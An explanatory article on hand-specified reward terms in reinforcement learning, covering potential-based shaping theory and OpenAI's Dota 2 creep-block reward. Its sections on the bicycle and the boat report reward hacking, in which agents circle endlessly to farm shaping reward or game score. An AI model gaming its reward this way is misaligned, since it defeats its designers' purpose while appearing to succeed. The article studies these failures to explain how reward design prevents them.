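# Hand-specified reward terms in reinforcement learning: what they teach an agent and what its success then shows

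## How a reward term steers learning, and when it changes the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It gradually comes to favour actions that were followed by larger rewards, without being told which actions are right. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play board games and video games, drive simulated racing cars, control walking robots and, more recently, answer questions as language models.

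Designers write the reward, which in the simplest case records only the result, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. Very often they add terms that reward intermediate behaviour they expect to help, such as lifting the feet while walking, calling a tool before answering or, in the video game Dota 2, standing in the path of one's own advancing soldiers to slow them down. If an agent trained with such a term shows the behaviour, an observer who sees only the finished agent cannot tell whether it found the behaviour on its own or learned it because the term rewarded it. How much an added term can do, and when it changes the agent's goal, can partly be worked out with simple arithmetic.

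### Agent, policy and return

The agent is the part of the system that senses and acts. Jette Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), pictures it as a small tin robot, like an old vacuum cleaner. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to an action. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

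Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counted less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₖ is the reward that arrives k steps from now, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90 percent of its full value, one a hundred steps away for 37 percent, and one five hundred steps away for less than 1 percent. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

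When designers add terms, the reward at each step becomes

R = R_task + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

where R_task is the reward for the result they want, each further R is a reward term for some sub-behaviour, and each w is that term's weight. Because the return is a sum, it splits in the same way. Take a single added term, and write J for the task return that a policy earns on average and N for the discounted amount of the extra behaviour that it produces. The policy's total is then J + wN. Suppose policy A is better at the task and policy B produces more of the extra behaviour. B overtakes A when

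w × (N_B − N_A) > J_A − J_B.

A still ranks first if the weight is small enough, at least when these two are the only options. Problems arise when some policy can make N very large.

### Why sparse rewards are slow, and what a term adds

A reward is called sparse if the agent rarely receives it, for example only at the end of a game. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a soccer game in which the player gets credit or blame only after a goal. Many actions precede each goal, and the learner has to work out which of them deserved the credit. Randløv describes the same difficulty for an agent riding a bicycle. The agent turns the handlebars slightly back and forth, then is punished when the bicycle falls over. Some of those turns caused the fall, but others may have delayed it.

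The mechanics are easiest to see in Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the only reward lies at a distant goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every update leaves the estimates at zero. The first success changes only the estimate for the final move. The next success can change the estimate for the move before it, so in the plainest version of the algorithm the reward's effect spreads back one step per successful run. Refinements spread it faster. Randløv's agent kept a fading record of its recent choices and divided each punishment among them. Randløv puts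 the usual half-life of such a record at about 35 steps.

An agent that is rewarded only for completing a task has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. If the task requires picking the right one of two actions twenty times in a row, an agent that starts by choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If each correct choice immediately earns a small reward, the agent can learn the twenty choices one after another, in a few tries each. Designers add this kind of term, called a shaping reward, to make the task easier to learn, not because they want the rewarded behaviour for its own sake.

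Adding reward terms loses some of the benefit of sparse evaluation. Randløv partly blames sparse evaluation for slow learning, but also considers it a great practical advantage, because the person who sets up the training need not know how to solve the problem. An example is Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself and had come close to expert strength by 1995. It played one opening position differently from the experts, and analysis showed that its line of play was better. Rewarding the program for following expert openings would have made that discovery less likely.

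### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known case of a shaping reward gone wrong comes from Randløv's own work. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In the balancing task, the agent observed how far the bicycle leaned, how that lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It could twist the handlebars and shift its weight, and its only feedback was a punishment for falling. In the early rounds its longest ride was 7 metres, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, when training stopped.

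Riding to a goal is harder, because the agent has to solve two problems at once. The first attempt therefore rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal and did not punish it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, observe that the circling was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal, then moved away on the other half without being punished.

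Klassen reduces the problem to a toy version without discounting. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward therefore earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 per round trip. An agent that repeats this indefinitely eventually collects more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

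A boat in the racing game CoastRunners also went round in circles, but the fault lay in the task reward itself, not in an added shaping term. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the game's own score, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

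### When a loop beats the goal

A small example shows how large a bonus has to be before it changes the goal. Let γ = 0.99. From its starting point, the agent can either head for a goal that gives a reward of 10 after ten steps or follow a four-step loop back to the start. The designer adds a bonus b for each lap.

Heading straight for the goal is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.04. Looping forever brings in b after 4 steps, again after 8, after 12, and so on:

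b × (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + …) = b × 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.4b.

Looping earns a higher return when 24.4b exceeds 9.04, which means b is above about 0.37. A bonus of less than 4 percent of the prize is therefore enough to make the agent loop instead of collecting the prize.

Considering a single lap gives the same threshold. Circling once first delays the goal by four steps, which lowers its present value from 9.04 to 8.69. The lap earns a bonus worth 0.96b. If the bonus exceeds the loss once, it does so every time the agent returns to the start, so the agent does best by circling forever.

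The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. The bonus must exceed about 1.8 when γ = 0.9, but only 0.04 when γ = 0.999. Designers raise γ to make an agent plan far ahead, but this also makes repeatable bonuses more dangerous.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping reward that avoids the problem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The agent then receives, for each move from s to s′,

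F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping gives the agent a reward equal to the discounted change in a potential function, Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which gives Φ itself as a reward at each step, so an agent could accumulate reward by staying in a state with high potential. Under the potential-based form, the agent gains reward when its position improves and loses reward when its position gets worse.

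The first half of Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem is that this form is sufficient, meaning that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. We can see why by adding up what the shaping contributes to the return of an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃.

- First move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Second move, multiplied by γ because it comes one step later: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
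- Third move, multiplied by γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive part of each line cancels the negative part of the next. The sum telescopes, and after n moves all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these two quantities shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen's slides show the same result using value estimates. For any policy, the expected return of each action in state s falls by exactly Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

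In the loop example, suppose one state on the lap has a potential of 1 and every other state, including the start and the goal, has a potential of 0. The agent earns 0.99 for entering the special state. It receives −1 for leaving, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes a step later. The two rewards cancel, so the lap returns 0 and the goal still returns 9.04, however large the designer makes the potential. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes the potential as a landscape over the states, in which no round trip can yield a net gain.

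The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. If the designer leaves it out and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), then with a potential of 1 the agent gains 1 on entering and loses 0.99 on leaving, after discounting. The net gain of 0.01 per lap is harmless, but with a potential above about 36, looping again yields more reward than reaching the goal.

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward, so it cannot correct a task reward that makes the wrong behaviour optimal. If the CoastRunners boat earns the most task reward by circling in the lagoon, circling there is still the best policy with shaping.

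### What "necessary" means

The second half of the theorem is that the potential-based form is necessary. Lu and colleagues prove a version for games with several players: if a shaping reward does not have this form, there may exist some transition rule and some task reward for which adding it changes the best policy. Other kinds of bonus may still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks.

Their proof uses a three-state task in which the shaping reward changes which route is best. From the first state, one action leads straight to the third, and another leads there through the second. Suppose the task reward is 0.5 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering the second state, with no penalty for leaving it. The direct route is better without the bonus (0.5 against 0), but the detour is better with it (1 against 0.5). The general proof constructs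 such a task for any shaping reward that is not potential-based by setting the task reward for the direct route to half the amount by which the detour's shaping reward exceeds the direct route's.

If the task had given a reward of 5 for the direct route, the same bonus would not have changed the optimal policy. A designer who knows the task can therefore often use a plain bonus safely. The potential-based form is *necessary* only for a guarantee that holds whatever the task is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task, a wider set than the potential-based ones. For a known task, the designer can test a bonus by comparing w × (N_B − N_A) with J_A − J_B. But the designer has to make this comparison for every policy the agent might find, including unforeseen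 ones, as riding in circles presumably was for Randløv and Alstrøm.

### Limits of the guarantee

When an episode ends after n moves, the cancellation leaves a remainder, γⁿΦ(sₙ), that depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000; the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first goal earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, roughly 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state the episode stops in, even if it stops only because time runs out. The final shaping term then cancels the shaping reward the agent built up on the way. A state that ends one episode can keep its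 usual potential in another episode that continues past it.

Even a constant c added to the reward at every step can change the best policy when episodes terminate, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A positive constant rewards the agent for making the episode last longer. In an endless task, the constant has no effect on the best policy because it is potential-based shaping with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) everywhere.

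When several agents learn together, as in self-play, there is usually no single best policy. The nearest equivalent is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, but they also showed that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

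Their experiment used a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a state where both agents need to choose the same action. They get 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. Pairs of Q-learners settled on the best outcome 72 percent of the time without shaping, and 100 percent of the time with a potential that favoured matching. With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never did, and instead took the safe route, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. Devlin and Kudenko then tried bonuses that were not potential-based, giving 10 for entering the state where the agents had to match and 30 for ending up mismatched. These made a mismatch worth 30 in total and a match worth 20, and the agents learned to mismatch. Grześ adds that the episode rule applies here too. If play stops at the mismatched state and that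 state has a large enough potential, mismatching becomes an equilibrium even under potential-based shaping.

### The same optimum, a different learner

All these results concern the best policy or the set of equilibria, but a real agent trains for a limited time and ends with whatever policy it has reached by then.

Wiewiora's paper explains what potential-based shaping does during learning. Suppose one Q-learner receives the shaping reward, and another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its initial estimates for state s. If the two go through the same experiences, they make identical updates at every step. If they also choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all such agents do, their choice probabilities are identical too. So for a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, shaping by a fixed potential amounts to an initial guess about which states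 are good, which enough experience eventually overrides.

Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are below the true values, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach a goal for the first time. Optimistic initial estimates reduce this to polynomial time if the environment is deterministic. A potential can therefore slow learning as well as speed it up, even though the best policy stays the same.

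A designer can avoid a bad guess by using the true value of each state as its potential. Every best move then earns exactly zero and every worse move earns less, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead. Müller and Kudenko tested this case on a 25-by-25 grid that the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0, but it had still not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. With a start at 1, each action's estimate fell once the agent tried it, so the agent had to try them all. With a start at −1, the first action it tried, good or bad, got a higher estimate than the untried ones, so the agent kept repeating it.

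They also point out that ordinary potentials give misleading signals on single steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a state with potential 100 to one with potential 101 has made progress, but it receives 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. The discrepancy cancels over a whole run, but early in training it can still teach the agent to avoid a good move.

Outside experiments of this kind, designers have to approximate the true values, since knowing them would amount to having solved the task. In one of the grid worlds that Ng, Harada and Russell used, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They roughly estimated the steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. The resulting shaping term adds human knowledge about the task to the reward. The theorem guarantees that this term does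 not change the best policy, but not that an agent would have found the same behaviour without it in the training time available. If agents generally would have, there would be little reason to use shaping.

### Annealing, paying on success, paying once

Designers can also limit a term's effect in other ways, and many current rewards use these methods instead of potentials.

A designer can anneal the term, starting it at full weight and gradually reducing it to zero. *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman) describes a similar method, which builds prior beliefs into the reward and lets them decay with experience. Some language model developers also anneal bonuses. While the weight is high, the agent is learning to do something other than the task. In the loop example, a bonus that starts at 1 makes looping the best policy until the weight falls to 0.37. By then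 the agent may have practiced looping for so long that it rarely explores far enough to discover that the goal is now better, so the bonus can still affect the policy after it has been removed. Annealing a potential is safer. The original proofs assumed a fixed potential, but *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) shows that the best policy also stays the same when the potential changes during learning, although the shaping is then no longer equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates.

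Another way is to give the term only when the agent succeeds at the task. An agent that loops forever then earns nothing, which rules out the worst case, but an agent can still add needless laps before finishing. If reaching the goal earns 10, plus b for each lap completed beforehand, a first lap is worthwhile once b exceeds about 0.41, and with b = 1 the best policy is to complete fifteen laps and then finish. Capping the number of rewarded laps would limit this. The larger drawback is that the term becomes as sparse as the task reward, so it doesn't help the agent find its first success. It is useful mainly for steering an agent that already succeeds some of the time towards one way of succeeding over another.

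The designer can also give the bonus only once per episode. In the loop example, the agent still takes a detour whenever b exceeds 0.37, because one lap lowers the goal's discounted value by 0.36 and adds 0.96b in bonus. But it takes only one lap before heading for the goal, so the task return falls by at most 0.36, however large the bonus. The agent's state must include whether it has already collected the bonus; otherwise two situations that look identical to it will give different rewards. Klassen's slides show how Ng, Harada and Russell handled this in a second grid world, where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They enlarged the state to record the flags collected so far and made the potential rise with that number. Walking over the first flag's square again doesn't change the count, so the agent gains nothing by it.

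## The creep-blocking reward in OpenAI's 1v1 Dota bot

In August 2017 OpenAI presented a program that beat leading professionals at Dota 2 in one-against-one (1v1) matches. The program opened each match by holding back its own soldiers, which players call creep blocking. OpenAI had trained it to do this with a reward specifically for blocking. Ten months later OpenAI reported that another of its agents had learned to block without such a reward. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of what the reward contributed, though OpenAI published few details about either.

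### Why players hold back their own creeps

In a full game of Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Each team also has a constant stream of small soldiers called creeps, which no player controls (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Creeps walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. OpenAI's 2017 bot played a much smaller game, a duel in the middle lane in which both sides played the hero Shadow Fiend.

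Creeps are the main source of income early in a match. The hero who strikes the killing blow on a creep, known as the last hit, earns extra gold, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's beginner glossary. Heroes spend gold on items that make them stronger. They also gain experience when enemy creeps die nearby. Opposing waves of creeps always meet at the same spot if nobody interferes, according to the gaming site Sportskeeda, and a hero needs to be near that spot to collect the gold and experience. Heroes are safer collecting them near their own defensive tower than near the enemy's.

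A hero can move the meeting point by blocking its own creeps. Creeps cannot walk through a hero, so a player who zigzags just in front of them slows the whole wave. To use made-up numbers, suppose the two waves start 120 metres apart and each walks at 3 metres per second. They meet after 20 seconds, 60 metres from either start. If only one hero blocks, and slows its wave to half speed, the waves meet after about 27 seconds, 40 metres from that hero's side. If both heroes block equally well, the waves meet later but still in the middle, so a hero brings the meeting point closer to its own side only by blocking better than the opponent.

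Blocking creeps in the middle lane also gives a player the advantage of high ground. bo3.gg's *Dota 2 Creep Control Techniques* explains that a player who keeps the creeps nearer home can finish them off more easily from above, while a ranged enemy hero attacking uphill has a 25 percent chance of missing. Both players in this duel used Shadow Fiend, a ranged hero, so whichever side lost the blocking contest faced that chance of missing.

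Blocking is hard to learn from a sparse reward such as the result of a match. The hero has to keep moving sideways as the creeps try to walk around it, and a few wrong moves let them get past. An untrained agent moving at random might delay the creeps by a fraction of a second, which would gain it at most one more last hit much later.

### What OpenAI said, and when

On 11 August 2017 the bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International, the game's largest tournament. OpenAI announced the win in *Dota 2* (2017), writing that the bot had learned the game "from scratch by self-play", which means training against copies or past versions of itself. According to OpenAI, the bot used neither tree search nor imitation learning (copying recorded behaviour, usually that of people), and it learned through self-play alone how to influence the opponent's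 creeps. The announcement did not mention creep blocking or describe the reward.

The next day Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, used the announcement to guess how the bot might work. Irpan thought a reward only for winning was barely possible and expected partial credit for experience, gold or health. Irpan also listed six questions whose answers would determine how impressive the result was, including how OpenAI had defined the reward. The list did not include whether a single policy played the whole match, which the announcement gave no reason to doubt.

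On 14 August, The Verge reported in *Did Elon Musk's AI champ destroy humans at video games?* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and technology chief, had confirmed that some parts of the bot were hand-made. The game's programming interface gave the bot exact data, such as distances. OpenAI had hardcoded certain techniques, including which items to use, and had used reinforcement learning to teach the bot some strategies, including the creep block. The Verge concluded that the bot had taught itself "(nearly) everything it knows".

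Two days later OpenAI published its own fuller account, *More on Dota 2* (2017). The bot received feedback on winning and on basic measures such as health and last hits. The team had approved a few dozen item builds, or lists of items for a hero to buy, and picked one for evaluation. It had also "separately trained" the opening block with "traditional RL techniques", because the block happens before the opponent appears. After the bot played the professional Arteezy, the team updated the block model, which raised the bot's TrueSkill, a rating computed from wins and losses, by one point.

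The one-point gain was small, since by OpenAI's later figures semi-professional play corresponded to about 70 points and its best 1v1 bot reached 90. The gain came from replacing one block model with a better one, so it does not measure the value of the block as a whole. That value is unknown because OpenAI did not publish an ablation comparing the bot with its block to the same bot without one.

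In November 2017, Brockman gave a different account of how the block began on Y Combinator's podcast, in *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*. He described about a month of behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. He had downloaded replays of expert players and trained a network to predict their actions. Early versions ran to the middle of the map and sometimes zigzagged as if blocking creeps, even though none were around. Once the network blocked fairly reliably, Brockman handed it to a colleague, whom the transcript calls Jay, to fine-tune with reinforcement learning. Brockman considered the result the best creep block anyone had seen.

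On 25 June, OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five, its system for the five-against-five game, and explained that the 1v1 bot had learned creep blocking through "traditional RL with a 'creep block' reward". It also wrote that both systems learned entirely from self-play, starting from random parameters and without human replays.

### How far these statements fit together

According to every account from 14 August 2017 onwards, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach creep blocking as a separate skill. A hero practising before any opponent appears is not learning from self-play in the usual sense, so the original claim that the bot learned "from scratch by self-play" can be accurate only for the policy that played the rest of the match. OpenAI seems to have used "the bot" to mean only that policy. In June 2018 it again credited self-play with everything the 1v1 bot had learned, and described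 the creep-block reward further down the same page.

The team could train the block separately because the agent can practice it without an opponent, but this does not show that separate training was necessary. In a self-play match both sides can block, and the side that blocks better improves its chances later in the match. Separate training is easier because the practice runs are short, the agent has no opposing strategy to learn about, and the team can measure success directly.

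The podcast is harder to reconcile with the rest. If the network that Brockman cloned and Jay fine-tuned was the one that played at The International, then part of the bot began with human replays, and the company's denials in August 2017 and June 2018 were wrong about that part. But Brockman did not say which version played there. The team may have tried the clone first and later replaced it with a network trained from random parameters. The team changed the block model at least once during the tournament, although that update may only have been further training of the same network.

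There is evidence on both sides. Brockman called the block his one machine learning contribution to the project, which would be an odd way to describe work the team had thrown away. But he is also listed first on the June 2018 post that denies any use of human replays. The podcast was an informal conversation three months after the event, and he was unsure of other details. For example, he thought the bot had beaten the professional SumaiL 5–0, but OpenAI's August post gave the score as 6–0. In the same post, OpenAI mentioned its 5.8 million recorded games only as a starting point for five-against-five.

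OpenAI does not seem to have published the training history of the 1v1 block model, so what the final bot contained remains uncertain. In a later technical paper, Berner and colleagues write that their system used data from human games only to vary the items that heroes bought during training, but that system was OpenAI Five, not the 1v1 bot.

How much credit the reward deserves depends on whether training started from the cloned network or from random parameters. A cloned network already zigzags some of the time, so the reward only has to teach it when the movement works and how to do it better. Brockman meant this when he said that the clone had learned the actions without the intent. A network that starts from random parameters must also discover the movement. If the final block developed from the clone, its quality is weak evidence that a reward term alone could have taught it.

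### Two invented versions of the reward

OpenAI mentioned the creep-block reward but does not appear to have published its formula. Berner and colleagues' detailed reward table for OpenAI Five has no entry for creep blocking, so the two versions below are invented. They use the same imaginary lane as before, where creeps walk at 3 metres per second and practice ends when they reach the 60-metre mark.

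**A payment for delay.** Each second, the designer compares how far the creeps moved with the 3 metres they would have walked unhindered, and pays 0.1 for every second's worth of progress lost. At half speed they lose half a second each second, so the agent earns 0.05. Without discounting, the total is

0.1 × (T − 20),

where T is the number of seconds the creeps take to arrive. An agent that stands aside earns nothing. One that holds the creeps to half speed delays them until T = 40 and earns 2. A clumsy attempt that delays them by only two seconds still earns 0.2, so the agent has something to improve on from early in training.

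This reward keeps growing for as long as the creeps are delayed. A hero that could stop them completely would earn 0.1 per second forever, so practice needs a time limit. If the designer added this reward term to the reward for the whole match, the agent might also keep blocking later waves when it should be fighting or collecting last hits. Training a separate network for the opening avoids this, because the term never enters the main policy's return. But the block network's training doesn't measure whether an extra second of delay helps later in the match, so the team has to test the combined bot in full matches to find out.

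**A potential based on the creeps' position.** Potential-based shaping, which under the conditions already described leaves the best policy unchanged, might look like a safer choice. Let x be the distance in metres that the creeps have walked, and let

Φ = −x/10,

so that the potential is higher when the creeps are further back. With γ = 1, the agent receives Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move. Unhindered creeps cost it 0.3 per second for 20 seconds, a total of −6. Creeps at half speed cost it 0.15 per second for 40 seconds, which is also −6.

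The total shaping reward depends only on where the creeps start and finish, and both points are fixed. A perfect block therefore earns exactly as much as no block, so this reward cannot by itself train a separate blocking module. Without a task reward, all policies are equally good, and adding the shaping reward does not change that.

Discounting does not reliably solve the problem, because the agent's preference then depends on an arbitrary choice of where the potential is zero. With γ = 0.99 per second, the total becomes −4.91 without a block and −4.01 with one that halves the creeps' speed, so the agent prefers delay. If the designer instead uses Φ = (60 − x)/10, both totals are −6. With Φ = (80 − x)/10, they are −6.36 without a block and −6.66 with one, so the agent does better to let the creeps run. These differences come from the potential left over at the end of practice. Grześ's rule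 of setting the final potential to zero removes them and makes the agent indifferent again.

A designer could make the position version work by ending practice at a fixed time. After 20 seconds, unhindered creeps have walked 60 metres and creeps at half speed only 30. With the original potential and γ = 1, the totals are −6 and −3, so the agent learns to block. Letting the meeting point move has a similar effect. When only one side blocked in the earlier example, the waves met at 40 metres instead of 60, which would give a total of −4 instead of −6. In both variants, the creeps' final position becomes the goal, so the shaping term acts as a task reward.

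In a full match, the position potential could work as intended. The rewards for winning, last hits and health would give the agent a reason to hold back its creeps, and the potential would only draw its attention to them earlier. A module that practises only the opening needs some reward that makes blocking worthwhile in itself.

### The model that blocked without the reward

OpenAI's June 2018 post also reported, among its surprising findings, that a two-against-two (2v2) model had learned to creep block "without any special guidance or reward". A member of the team had left the model training while he was on holiday, to see how much further it would improve, and it had learned the behaviour by the time he came back.

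One such run is enough to show that reinforcement learning can produce creep blocking in Dota 2 without a specific reward for it. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, published the same day, made the broader claim that researchers "had to teach" the 1v1 bot to block and that the new five-hero bots learned it on their own. OpenAI's account doesn't fully support this. It attributes the discovery to a 2v2 model, and it shows that the team taught the 1v1 bot to block, but not that this was necessary.

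OpenAI did not report how long the 2v2 model had trained before it began to block, or how much longer it would have needed to match the specialised network. It gave no measure of how well the model blocked, such as the delay in seconds or where the waves met. It also described only one run, and would have had little reason to mention any other models that trained for as long without learning to block.

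OpenAI says the 2v2 model received no *special* reward for creep blocking, but that doesn't rule out the usual shaping terms. The 1v1 bot's main reward included terms for last hits and kills as well as victory, and the 2v2 model's may have been similar. If so, a good block would have raised its reward fairly soon, through extra last hits near its own side. Blocking would then have been much easier to learn than if its only benefit were a slightly better chance of winning the match. OpenAI also trained a 1v1 agent on wins and losses alone, but it did not say whether that agent blocked.

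The finding therefore leaves open whether the 1v1 bot would have learned to block in time for the tournament without a separate reward. Brockman told Y Combinator that the team's experiments typically lasted up to two weeks, and the team was working towards a fixed date, so the reward may have been useful even if a longer run would have made it unnecessary. To measure how much time it saved, OpenAI would have had to train the same agent several times with the reward and several times without it, and record when blocking appeared.

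### Behaviour that no term named

The 1v1 bot also learned things its designers had not thought of. On the Wednesday of the tournament, about three hours before Arteezy was due to play, the team tested the newest version and saw it take needless damage during the first wave of creeps. Their semi-professional tester called it broken and went in to kill it, but the bot fought back and won. Brockman told Y Combinator that this happened five times before the tester worked out how to beat it.

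The team called the behaviour baiting. In the same podcast, Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, described it as a major example of something the bot had learned without an explicit incentive. The reward may even have discouraged it, because health was one of the measures included. Taking damage presumably brought an immediate penalty, which the gain from the fight that followed had to outweigh. The reward also included kills, so the bot had a reason to draw opponents in, but looking weak, unlike blocking creeps, had no reward term of its own.

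Baiting was also a poor strategy against strong opponents. Brockman thought it had worked because of the particular bots the agent trained against. Continued self-play removed the weakness within hours, as the agent learned to counter the bait. In the meantime, the team used Monday's bot for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the match, and finished joining them 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived. The opening block also had its own model, so the bot he first faced apparently switched between three networks. Sidor stood beside him, ready to distract him when the networks changed in case the bot did something silly.

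A smaller discovery is better evidence that the bot could find things by itself. SumaiL noticed that it had learned to cast its main attack spell, the raze, out of the enemy's sight. An opponent carrying an item called a magic wand gains a charge from spells cast in view, but not from spells cast out of sight, and can later spend the charges to recover health. According to OpenAI, the bot was exploiting this rule, which the team had not known about. The designers therefore could not have written a reward for using it.

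What the bot learned still depended on the situations its designers had included in training. On the Monday, the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand unusually early. None of the approved item builds included an early wand, so the bot had never faced an opponent with so many charges. The team added the build to the list and let training continue. They had made similar corrections before. OpenAI wrote that its first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but became confused against people until the team randomised properties such as health and speed during training. When a test player later began to beat the 1v1 bot consistently, the team increased the randomisation and he started to lose.

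The public then found more gaps in the bot's play at an event during The International, where people played over 1,000 games against it and tried to beat it by any means. OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three kinds. Some players bought two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that made them much faster than the bot at the start. This got them an early kill, and they used that advantage to get another. A few very skilled players killed the bot at level one by landing three to five razes in quick succession. Others used creep pulling, which means luring creeps off their path to chase a hero. They repeatedly lured away the bot's newly created creeps from behind its towers, until dozens were following them around the map and the bot's tower eventually fell.

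Andreas Theodorou, a games researcher at the University of Bath, told The Verge that the bot had not looked flexible enough. Brockman replied that once the bot had learned a strategy, it would not fall for it again. Both remarks fit what happened with Pajkatt's wand, because the bot could adapt through further training but could not work out an answer during the match.

All three methods put the main policy in situations it had rarely or never met in self-play, and that policy had learned without the creep-block reward, so these failures do not show that the reward made the bot brittle. But creep pulling does show how much the bot's blocking could mislead people about its wider skill. Blocking and pulling both interfere with the creeps' march, and a person who understood why blocking helps would probably see why pulling is dangerous. In the bot, a separate network handled the opening block,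 while the main policy had to deal with the pulls. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that either could use what the other had learned about creeps.

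## The full reward function of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five used copies of a single policy to control all five heroes for the whole match, including the opening. The team trained this policy with a single reward function. Berner and colleagues list every term with its weight. The team wrote the function at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later.

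OpenAI Five was meant to beat professional players. A match lasts about 45 minutes and the policy chooses an action 7.5 times a second, so the reward for winning comes only after about 20,000 actions. The other terms reward things that players generally agree are good, such as collecting gold and destroying buildings.

### The reward table

These are the main terms. "Whole team" means that each of the five heroes receives the full amount.

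| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5, depending on the tower | Whole team |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Whole team |
| Change in an ancient's health | 5 × the fraction changed | Whole team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Whole team |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Change in the hero's health | 2 × the change on an adjusted scale | One hero |
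| Change in the hero's mana | 0.75 × the fraction changed | One hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Last hit on a creep | −0.16 | One hero |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | One hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | One hero |

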